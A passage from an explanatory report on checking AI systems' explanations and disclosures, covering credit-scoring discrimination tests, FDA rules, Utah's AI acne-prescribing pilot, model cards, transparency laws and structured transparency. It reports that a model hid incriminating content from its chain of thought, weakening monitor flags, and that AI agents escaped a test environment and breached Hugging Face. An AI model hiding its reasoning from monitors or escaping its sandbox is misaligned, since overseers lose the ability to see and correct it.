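| Characteristic swapped | Decisions that changed | Pairs needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | 2,555 |
| Age | 1.40% | 368 |
| Employment | 1.86% | 490 |
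| Foreign status | 2.27% | 301 |
| All four together | 4.25% | 160 |

The last column gives the paper's own figures. The average rates in the middle column imply lower numbers, about 106 pairs for all four characteristics and about 1,700 for sex and marital status, but these are still far more than one customer could test.

Strong discrimination is much easier to find. Le Merrer and Trédan relate their problem to the US employment regulator's rule of thumb, which treats a success rate below 80% of another group's as a warning sign. Suppose a system accepts 80 of 100 test profiles with the age set to 49, but only 60 of the same profiles with the age set to 62. The second success rate is 75% of the first, and at least 20 of the 100 pairs must be incoherent. A tester who picked pairs at random would need about 21 to have a 99% chance of finding an incoherent one.

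CK could not run even 21 tests. She can't apply again as a 49-year-old, and a company can limit the number of queries or ban people who send too many. A campaign group could recruit volunteers, as associations do to test nightclubs. But the volunteers would have to match on every factor the company may legitimately consider, and a short explanation does not list all of those factors.

The scores that the Vienna court's expert asked for would help here, provided they came with the data behind them. They concern other people, so under the CJEU's ruling they must go to an authority or court before CK can see any of them. An authority with a credit agency's stored decisions could search thousands of them by computer for incoherent pairs, and could rule out innocent causes of a mismatch, such as a change in the formula between two decisions. Le Merrer and Trédan hope for systems in which many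 users pool their observations, or for cryptographic methods that might prove a company used the model it described.

### Using an explanation that nobody has verified

Even so, an explanation that CK cannot verify may help her contest the decision, which is the main purpose the CJEU gave for the right. If D&B cites an unpaid bill that belongs to someone with a similar name, she can prove the mistake without seeing the formula. Such honest mistakes are probably more common than deliberate lies. Martens and colleagues include correcting erroneous reasoning among the main purposes of AI explanations.

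An explanation also commits the company to a version of events that others can test later. CK could not inspect D&B's model, but the good score D&B had shown her contradicted the refusal, which gave the Vienna court a reason to doubt the company. The court would not have had that reason if D&B had been allowed to say nothing. Similarly, Anna's explanation makes Bernd's acceptance suspicious.

Anna's explanation is even useful to her, since she can apply again a year after her move. But she cannot learn from it that she may have a claim for age discrimination, and because it sounds reasonable, it may discourage her from looking for one.

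## Physicians who review an AI's recommendations

The phone customer CK could not judge her own creditworthiness, so she needed the company's explanation to contest its decision. A physician who reads an AI's recommendation depends less on explanations, because she can examine the patient, look up the treatment guideline and reach her own conclusion. US law exempts software that advises physicians from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the physicians can review the basis of its advice for themselves.

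### The independent-review test

The exemption comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out its current, non-binding reading of the exemption. Software is not a device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing or a genetic sequence.
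2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The independent-review condition works as a disclosure rule for expert reviewers. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by telling the professional:

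- which professionals and which patients the software is for;
- what information it needs about the patient, and of what quality;
- in plain language, how the developer built and tested it, including the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies;
- how its logic applies to this patient, and what is missing or unexpected in the patient's data.

Developers may meet the condition in another way, but the FDA makes no exception for complex or proprietary software. It also recommends a layered presentation to avoid overloading the reader, with the information most relevant to the decision first and more detail available as appropriate.

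The difference between passing and failing can be small. The FDA describes two programs that analyse a database of clinical studies for results that fit the patient, one to rank cancer drugs and the other to rank depression treatments. The cancer program passes because it gives the physician the full study reports, with a note on the strength of each, and identifies the studies that most closely match the patient. The depression program does neither, so the FDA treats it as a device.

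A program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram also fails. Its developer tells physicians that it trained the program on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, but they cannot tell which parts of the patient's record the program considered, whether the developer tested it on separate data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

Physicians also need time to review advice, so software for urgent decisions, such as a sepsis alarm, cannot use the exemption. The FDA is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions, which gets worse when people have to act quickly. The National Law Review points out that the FDA might consider many health care situations time-critical.

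A physician can use the recommended information to judge whether the advice fits the patient and the published evidence, but not whether the stated basis actually produced the advice. This is hardly a concern with a program that applies a guideline by fixed rules, because it produces its advice by matching the patient to the guideline. A language model could choose a drug first and then find studies to support it, as chatbots sometimes do with their citations, and the physician would see the same screen. The FDA would not normally detect this before sale, because software that meets the four conditions does not need its review.

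### The acne pilot in Utah

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which its AI issues first prescriptions for acne. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the pilot is open to adults, offers only topical treatments, and does not cover severe acne. The AI can choose only from preapproved treatment pathways.

Local news outlet KSL reports in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that patients submit basic health information, including family history, and photos of their face in different lighting. In *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, Sunil (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the app also generates an "acne severity score".

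Nolla's app could not use the exemption for physicians' software. It analyses photos for a medical purpose, and the FDA counts those as medical images. It also makes recommendations directly to patients, and the FDA considers software that does so a device. Nolla may still not have needed permission, because the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some software. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted in ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the app needed FDA review and, if so, whether it got permission before the pilot. Utah can waive its own rules for a pilot but not federal ones.

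Utah's main safeguard is review by physicians, in three stages:

| Patients | When a physician reviews | What the physician reviews |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Before the prescription goes out | Every prescription |
| Up to about the 500th | Daily, after the AI has issued prescriptions | The AI's decisions |
| Later patients | Weekly, after the AI has issued prescriptions | A sample |

Accounts differ slightly on where the second stage ends. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, told KSL that it covers the "next approximately 500 patients", so it would end nearer the 600th patient.

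The errors physicians can catch depend on which records they see. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) leaves oversight methods to the company's proposal and safety protocol, attached as Schedule B. KSL reports that physicians review the AI's recommendation but does not report whether they also get the photos, the severity score or any reasons for the recommendation.

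With the photos and the medical history, a physician can check whether the patient has acne at all, whether it is mild enough for a cream, and whether there is a reason to avoid the chosen drug, such as pregnancy. With only the score and the recommendation, she could check little more than whether the treatment suits the score. The short list of treatments helps her in either case, because it leaves few ways for the AI to be wrong.

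State officials get a different set of records. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, an applicant gives the office a demo or test environment in which staff can try to make the product fail. If the product includes generative AI, the applicant also provides the test cases from its own attempts to make it fail. During the pilot, Nolla sends monthly reports, which the office's director described to KSL as "things like the number of patients that they've served, any outcomes they've observed". According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, staff verify key figures in companies' reports, and the reports are not for submitting identifiable patient records.

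Outside auditors vetted by the office can get data on individual patients, but the agreement requires Nolla to de-identify it. US health-privacy rules treat full-face photos as identifying, so auditors of an acne app might not receive the photos. Without them, an auditor could check Nolla's statistics but not re-examine the diagnoses behind them.

Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's treatment recommendations in real cases. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that a clinical tool ordinarily has to reach a set agreement rate before human review becomes lighter. But a high rate is much stronger evidence if the clinicians chose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice. If they saw the AI's choice first, some of the agreement may be due to automation bias.

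### What a weekly sample can miss

Once the weekly checks begin, most patients will get a prescription that no physician reviews, although the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says every prescription in its pilots is issued under a supervising physician's licence. ASCO AI in Oncology does not give the size of Nolla's weekly sample, but we can easily calculate what samples of different sizes would miss.

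If a share *p* of prescriptions contain an error and a physician checks *n* prescriptions at random, the chance that she sees no error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 1% of prescriptions contain an error and she checks 20, that chance is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. The figures below assume that she recognises every error in her sample.

| Share of prescriptions with the error | Chance of missing it in 20 cases | In 50 cases | In 100 cases | Cases needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
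|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 0.5% | under 0.01% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 8% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 61% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 2,995 |

A weekly sample is good for catching a sudden, widespread failure. If a faulty update made the AI recommend the wrong treatment for 30% of patients, a physician who checked 20 cases a week would almost certainly notice within the first week.

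Rarer errors can go undetected for months. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes a separate Utah pilot in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Physicians there review every renewal at first, then a random sample of about 10%. Suppose Nolla used the same 10% rate and issued 200 prescriptions a week, so that a physician checked 20. An error in 1% of prescriptions would affect two patients a week. The physician would need about 15 weeks to have a 95% chance of seeing one case, and by then about 30 patients would have received a bad prescription. For an error in one prescription in 1,000, she would need nearly three years, which is longer than the one-year pilot.

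A physician who finds one error in 20 cases still does not know how common such errors are. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%, so it makes sense to pull more cases instead of waiting for next week's sample.

A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. This protects them, but 100 patients are too few to reliably reveal rare errors. An error that affects 1% of patients has a 37% chance of not occurring among them. Fadul told KSL that Nolla had also tested the system on more than 10,000 cases. A test of that size should reveal rare errors if the cases resemble the patients in the pilot and someone checked the answers carefully.

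Errors that fall mainly on one group are especially easy to miss. Suppose the app gives the wrong treatment to one in five patients with dark skin, and they make up 5% of its users. The overall error rate is then 1%, and a physician who reviews 20 random cases has an 82% chance of missing the problem. If she instead reviewed ten random cases from the affected group, the chance would fall to 11%. She would need to know which group to check, which is one reason the FDA wants developers to tell physicians about groups for whom a program is untested or unreliable.

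Utah has already reduced a similar risk in the refill pilot. Doctronic's AI used to become eligible for lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, so a rarely used type of drug could have reached lighter review after very few checks. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, each group of medications now needs 250 prescriptions of its own. The published stages for Nolla count patients rather than treatments, so a treatment that suits 2% of patients would come up only about twice in the first 100.

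Physicians in the state have also worried about oversight. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the refill pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it has since met with the board to work through the board's concerns about supervision, and that the board is well placed to point out where oversight is insufficient.

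Nolla can also find errors through weekly check-ins, after which patients who are not improving go to a clinician. These should catch treatments that irritate the skin or do nothing. They are less likely to catch an unnecessary prescription for someone whose skin would have cleared up anyway.

### Whether explanations help clinicians catch wrong advice

The calculations above assume a physician who recognises every error she is shown. Trials suggest that clinicians often follow wrong advice and that explanations do little to prevent this.

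Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI advice came from an ordinary model and some from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps of the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

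| What the clinicians saw | Change from their unaided accuracy of 73% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | up 2.9 percentage points |
| Ordinary model with heat map | up 4.4 points |
| Biased model | down 11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | down 9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost to the biased model, and even that difference could easily be due to chance. This is a discouraging result for disclosure, because the readers were experts and the heat maps faithfully showed the bias. In some cases they pointed to low bone density as the reason for diagnosing pneumonia, which should have made any clinician suspicious.

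Heat maps are hard to interpret. Language models can give their reasons in ordinary medical prose, but this may make matters worse. Martens and colleagues warn that a doctor may follow flawed advice because the explanation matches her own understanding of the problem, even though the model works differently. They argue this rather than showing it in a trial, but it is consistent with the experiments with ordinary users, in which explanations increased reliance on both wrong and right answers.

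In a more recent trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) asked 44 physicians in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. One group could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, while the other group's recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

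The physicians with unaltered advice scored about 85% on average, and those with flawed advice scored about 73%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If the flawed advice lowered scores only in the three cases that contained errors, it lowered them by about 28 points in those cases. The trial was small and compared unaltered advice with flawed advice, not advice with and without reasons, so it cannot show whether a written explanation helps or hurts. It suggests that expertise and a course on AI are not enough protection against flawed advice.

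These findings make Utah's weekly sample look weaker. If a physician recognised only half of the errors she reviewed, she would need about 600 cases instead of 299 to have a 95% chance of noticing an error that affects 1% of prescriptions. At 20 cases a week, that would take about 30 weeks. A simple precaution would be to show her the photos and medical history first and have her record her own choice of treatment before seeing the AI's. The AI's recommendation then could not influence her choice, and the agreement rate would be more informative.

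Even this would test only whether the AI's prescriptions are right, not how it arrives at them. Suppose the severity score partly reflects how brightly lit the photos are. As long as most patients use similar lighting, a physician could approve many sound prescriptions without seeing any sign of the problem, and a written explanation that mentioned only spots and oily skin would seem reasonable to her. To find the flaw, someone would have to run photos of the same face in different light through the app and compare the scores, which requires access to the system, not just its recommendations.

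## Model cards and the documentation that laws require

Nolla could test whether lighting affects its app's severity score and publish the results in a model card, the usual format for such results. A model card describes a model as a whole, so it cannot explain an individual patient's prescription, but it can help a reader judge how generally the results apply.

### The original proposal

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers release a one- to two-page document with each trained model. Developers at the time published little about where their models failed, and people often discovered the failures by experiencing them. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems did not detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that computer vision systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned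 women.

The proposed card has nine sections, which Mitchell and colleagues filled in for a model that detects smiles:

| Section | What the developer should state | Smile detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact | Google and University of Toronto researchers, 2018, version 1, a neural network |
| Intended use | Planned uses and users, and uses to avoid | Finding smiling photos or adding cartoon smiles, but not judging emotions |
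| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and surroundings that may affect performance | Results by age and gender; race, skin type, camera, lighting and humidity listed as relevant |
| Metrics | Measures of error, and the reasons for choosing them | Four error rates, with 95% confidence intervals |
| Evaluation data | Data used for testing | The test part of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photos |
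| Training data | The same detail if possible, or at least the mix of groups in the data | The training part of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors | The detector often labels older men as smiling when they are not |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, steps taken to reduce them | The photos show public figures |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining gaps and further tests | No results by race or skin type |

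The quantitative analyses are the core of the card, because an average can hide a serious problem in one group. Results broken down by only one trait at a time can hide one too. Mitchell and colleagues recall a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women and many Black people. However, the women were white secretaries and the Black people were male factory workers. A card that gave results by sex and by race, but not for the two together, would miss a problem specific to Black women, as the court did.

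A card for the acne app would list lighting, camera and skin type in its "factors" section. The company would have to report results for each or explain why it had none. Even the explanation would be useful, because a physician who knew that nobody had tested the app in dim light could look at dark photos more carefully.

Mitchell and colleagues also wrote a card for two versions of a model that scores online comments for toxicity. The early version performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the later one did much better. Readers could try much of the test themselves because the test sentences were based on an open-source set and the developer offered the model to outsiders. The training data were proprietary, so readers had to trust the developer about them.

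Mitchell and colleagues' proposal for model cards allows companies to keep some details private. They conceded that a card's accuracy depends on its creator's honesty, and they doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones. They wanted outside audits to complement the cards.

### What a reader can check in a 2026 system card

AI companies now publish much longer documents, usually called system cards because they also cover the safeguards around a model, such as filters and monitoring. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an index that presents 28 recent cards as trading cards, puts the one for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words, or more than 50 pages at 500 words a page.

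Some parts of model cards have become shorter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the training data in a single sentence, which states that OpenAI used "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to disclose at least the mix of groups in the data, even when the data themselves were secret.

The card's claims differ greatly in how far an outsider can check them:

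| Claim about GPT-6 Astra | What a check would require |
|---|---|
| Its scores on HealthBench, a test of health conversations | Ordinary paid access, because OpenAI has published the test |
| Its resistance to malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files rose from 96.23% to 99.79% | OpenAI's set of attacks |
| It replies more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol in difficult conversations taken from real use | Users' conversations, and the model without its outer safeguards |
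| It drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in over 54,000 internal coding tasks | The tasks, the model's records and the monitor that raised the flags |
| OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet its new security rules | Internal company records |
| OpenAI trained it on "diverse datasets" | Nothing would settle it, because the claim is too vague to be false |

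Readers can rerun very little of the testing reported in OpenAI's model card, but HealthBench shows why even that little matters. OpenAI published the card on 3 September and corrected the HealthBench scores on 22 September because it had misconfigured the test. During those 19 days, a reader who ran the published test could have noticed the mismatch. Outsiders could not detect a similar mistake in the internal coding tasks.

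Outsiders can't check some claims without access, but they can still look for weaknesses in the method. The model's failures to resist hidden instructions fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, or about 18-fold. But OpenAI created the attacks with the same automated approach that it used to train the model against attacks, so the model may do worse against a different kind of attacker. For jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, OpenAI dealt with this problem by taking half of the test prompts from an attacker it had not used in training. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in such attacks, also helped test the model.

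Flagged misbehaviour may have dropped partly because misbehaviour has become harder to detect. OpenAI also reports in the card that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and the monitor may rely partly on that text. Only someone with the underlying records could tell how much of the drop reflects better behaviour. OpenAI's admission is fairly credible, because a company has little reason to invent bad news about its own product.

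An outside organisation sometimes vouches for a result. The ARC Prize Foundation runs the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. When OpenAI launched the model, The Next Web (2026) quoted the foundation's Greg Kamradt as confirming that the model was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". Readers still have to trust Kamradt, but he does not sell the model.

When readers have only a company's word for a claim, they tend to learn of an error only when the company corrects it. In the first version of its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported that it had trained the model only on the public training questions of an earlier ARC test. The training data actually included the public test questions, and the card's chart showed scores on that public test set. Anthropic disclosed the mistake in a change log and replaced the chart with scores on questions it had not trained on.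 A reader who saw only the original card could not have known that the model had been trained on the test questions.

Some of the most important statements in model cards are judgements. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents. Outsiders can examine the evidence behind such a judgement, as the evaluation group METR has done, but they cannot check it by rerunning a test.

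### How completely companies fill in the documents

Large studies suggest that developers leave out the most useful parts of model cards. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often, although readers need the last two to decide whether a model suits a task. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and found a moderate association with more downloads. The analysed cards date from the early years of the format, and hobbyists and small teams wrote many of them.

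In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the latest edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 big companies on 100 indicators, giving one point for each adequate disclosure. The indicators cover the resources used to build a model, the model itself, and its use after release. One indicator is whether users can see the model's intermediate text, such as its chain of thought.

Seven companies submitted their own reports. Wan and colleagues compiled reports for the other six from public sources, with help from an AI agent whose findings they checked by hand. Two researchers independently scored each indicator and agreed in 89.4% of cases. The companies could then challenge their scores or publish more information, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

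The final average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba formed a middle group with an average of 36. The figures for testing are especially relevant to readers of system cards:

| What companies disclosed | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
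| Code and prompts for rerunning the capability tests | 2 |
| How far the training data overlapped with the test questions | 0 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for rerunning the risk tests | 1 |
| Results on how well safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for rerunning the safeguard tests | 0 |

Companies readily publish scores that help sell a model but seldom provide what a reader would need to reproduce them. They also don't adequately disclose how much the test problems overlap with the training data. This is a serious gap, as Anthropic's correction shows, because a high score may reflect either an ability to solve new problems or training on the same ones.

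The average had been 58 in 2024, but transparency declined less than the drop in scores suggests. Wan and colleagues made the criteria stricter, and 55 of the 100 indicators were new. The number of companies that submitted their own reports also fell from 14 to 7, and companies that do so tend to score higher. Still, some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions for its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31.

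The index measures how much a company discloses, not how accurate the disclosures are. A developer that rents its computers can even earn the point for energy use by saying that it doesn't have the figure and naming the supplier that does. IBM's score of 95 therefore means that the company is open about its model, not that the model is safe or that everything IBM discloses is true.

IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. It is less clear whether OpenAI could do the same. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points on training resources as the rest. Business customers can insist on documentation before they sign a contract, but individual users don't have that leverage. Wan and colleagues also found that developers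 of the models thought to have used the most computing power disclosed the least about it. They do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of these subjects, and they ask whether governments should step in.

### Documents with assigned readers in the European Union

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025), different readers receive different parts of the same record. The code covers models that can perform many kinds of task, including those behind chatbots. Signing is voluntary and offers developers a way to meet documentation duties that the AI Act imposes whether or not they sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused.

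The code's Model Documentation Form marks each item with the readers who may have it. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. National authorities supervise AI products in their own countries. Downstream providers are companies and other organisations that build products on someone else's model, such as a housing charity that builds a chatbot for tenants. Typical items are:

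| Item | Downstream providers | AI Office and national authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Intended uses and acceptable use policy | Yes | On request |
| Types and origins of the training data | Yes | On request |
| Hardware and software needed to use the model | Yes | No |
| How the developer obtained and selected the data | No | On request |
| Reasons for the main design choices in training | No | On request |
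| Computing power and energy used in training | No | On request |

The housing charity gets its items without having to give a reason. To get the restricted items, the AI Office must request them, explain the legal basis and purpose, and ask only for what it needs. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office. A developer may therefore fill in the restricted fields without anyone outside the company reading them.

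The form also has a field for evidence of the model's identity, such as a cryptographic hash, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the model file. An authority could use the hash to check that it is testing the model the developer documented.

Unlike Mitchell and colleagues' card, the form has no section for test results. The charity can learn from it where the training data came from, but not how often the model gets tenancy law wrong. The charity can ask the developer for more information it needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and the developer normally has 14 days to reply. But the developer may never have tested the model on tenancy law, so the charity would be wise to run its own tests.

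The tenant does not receive the form, but the AI Act gives the public a separate summary of the training content, for which the Commission has issued a template. In the summary, large developers list, among other things, the top 10% of internet domains by amount of text collected. The tenant could perhaps discover from this list that the landlords' forum was a major source of training data, but not that it influenced her answer.

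### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office can require a developer to hand over the documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. If that is not enough, or if the office suspects a serious risk across the Union, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must then provide access through its usual programming interface or other technical means, which can include the source code.

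Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Grounds for a fine include refusing access and supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

With these powers, the AI Office could check many of the claims in a system card. It could ask what OpenAI means by "diverse datasets", and it could test GPT-6 Astra without the outer safeguards that ordinary users encounter. A false answer could lead to a fine. But the AI Office has to suspect something before it can ask a useful question, and it must protect trade secrets in the answers. Readers of the card might never learn what the office found, unless the case led to a public decision.

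For high-risk systems such as credit scoring, the AI Act also requires keeping automatic logs, which cover individual events instead of the model as a whole.

### Two levels of public record in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard takes a simpler approach to layering. It applies to algorithmic tools in the public sector, and each record has two tiers:

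- Tier 1 is a short, plain-language account of what the tool does and why the public body uses it, with a contact address.
- Tier 2 covers the tool's owner and supplier, its role in decisions, human review, the type of model, the data, and the risks and impact assessments.

Anyone can read both tiers. A citizen can stop after the summary, while a journalist or a rival supplier can continue to the details and compare the two. Outsiders cannot make that comparison with the EU form because they cannot see the restricted part. But public bodies have to leave out anything they consider too sensitive to publish, and there is no confidential tier where a regulator could read it.

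The government made records under the standard mandatory for central departments in 2024, but the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 published records in January 2025. People who do not know that a tool exists cannot easily notice that its record is missing.

### Public and confidential reports in US states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to disclose some information to the public and some to the state. Large developers of frontier models, the most powerful kind, must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played. A company can meet this requirement by including the information in its system card, which was previously a voluntary document.

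California's Office of Emergency Services receives other reports confidentially. Large developers send it summaries of the risks from using models inside the company, normally every three months. They also have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". The public cannot obtain these reports under the state's public-records law, but from 2027 the office will publish an anonymised yearly overview of incidents.

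Under SB 53, a company may redact its public documents to protect trade secrets or security. It must describe the kind of information it removed, give its reasons and keep the full version for five years. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, and the full version will still exist if the state's attorney general investigates. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Readers must still trust the company on a judgement such as Anthropic's "low rather than very low", but lying about it could now be illegal.

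Reporting duties depend on which events the law counts as incidents. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, report that the breach of Hugging Face's systems by OpenAI's agents triggered no mandatory report. SB 53 defines critical safety incidents narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, and the agents had escaped from a testing environment. A shorter reporting deadline would have made no difference, because the law did not require a report.

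New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it covers large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. California divides disclosure between the public and the state in the same way.

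Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which takes effect on the same day as the New York law. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Unlike the public or a state office that waits for incident reports, an auditor could compare a company's published commitments with its internal records. How much the audits reveal will depend largely on the access auditors receive.

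Federal proposals could replace this patchwork. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) describes the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bipartisan bill that would have the Federal Trade Commission set disclosure rules for the largest models. Its lead co-sponsor, Don Beyer, wants the public to have some insight into training and testing without making companies give away their "secret sauce". Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, objects that the bill seems more likely to produce lawsuits than transparency. The FRONTIER Act is a separate federal bill. Goyal and colleagues note that some federal proposals would also require audits of frontier companies.

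### Who decides what becomes visible

All of these documents begin with the company's own account of itself. Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022), in *Reclaiming transparency*, argue that this is a poor substitute for transparency. They distinguish disclosure, in which outsiders see the original records, from communication, in which the holder of the records describes them. In communication, the company can choose the facts and the emphasis, and outsiders cannot check whether the description is accurate.

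Busuioc and colleagues compare this with the European Central Bank, which resisted releasing raw records and argued that transparency also meant structuring information so that the public could understand it. The aim is reasonable, but structuring the information gave the bank control over what the public understood. A system card raises the same problem, because OpenAI chose which tests to run on GPT-6 Astra, which results to include and how to summarise them.

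Busuioc and colleagues accept the common objection that most people could not make sense of an AI model's raw records, but point out that journalists, researchers and regulators often can, and that they can raise the alarm on behalf of everyone else. The tenant does not need to understand a test dataset herself if a tenants' organisation can hire someone who does.

Busuioc and colleagues wrote about a draft of the AI Act, before the EU adopted its present rules for general-purpose models. The final law addresses part of their objection. A developer still writes the first account, but the AI Office can demand the documents behind it, test the model and penalise false statements. The Illinois audits could provide a similar outside check on whether a company's account is accurate.

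The rest of the objection stands, because these checks mostly take place in private. Busuioc and colleagues warn that secrecy rules divide people into insiders, who can see the evidence, and outsiders, who have to rely on them. If the AI Office read OpenAI's records and took no action, the public could not tell whether the records showed no problem or the office had missed one. Publishing the regulator's or auditor's questions along with the conclusions would reduce this problem without exposing the records.

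A power to demand records is also useless if nobody can produce them. In the Netherlands, the tax authorities used a learning algorithm to assess claims for childcare benefits, and it disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. False accusations drove families into bankruptcy. Busuioc and colleagues recount that when victims challenged the decisions, officials said they could not access the algorithm's input data.

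## Structured transparency and audits that do not hand over the data

When a regulator reads a company's secret records, everyone else has to trust one more insider. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) describes ways to check sensitive data without creating more insiders. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules about who can know what, when, and what they can do with the knowledge. For example, a bomb-sniffing dog can indicate that a bag is safe without revealing what is in it.

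### Why organisations hesitate to share records

Trask and colleagues trace the difficulty to three problems:

- The copy problem: once an auditor has a copy of a credit agency's customer records, the agency has no technical control over what happens to them.
- The bundling problem: useful information often comes with information that nobody needs. A driver's licence proves someone's age only by also showing their name and address, since a date of birth cut out of the card would prove nothing.
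- The recursive oversight problem: a third party can look at everything and report only what matters, but then someone has to watch the third party.

*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) adds the edit problem, where a recipient cannot tell whether the sender changed the information before sending it. For example, a credit agency could delete its most awkward refusals before an audit.

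### The five components

Trask and colleagues divide structured transparency into five components. The last column applies each one to an audit of a credit agency:

| Component | What it guarantees | Who is protected from whom |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | People can process information without seeing it | The agency and its customers, from the auditor and from whoever runs the computer |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work back from the result to the data behind it | Customers, from anyone who reads the result |
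| Input verification | The information comes from the stated source and has the stated properties | The auditor, from an agency that supplies a different model or edited records |
| Output verification | The calculation was the agreed one | The auditor, from an agency that alters the test |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change the arrangement without the consent of those entitled to a say | Each party, from the others |

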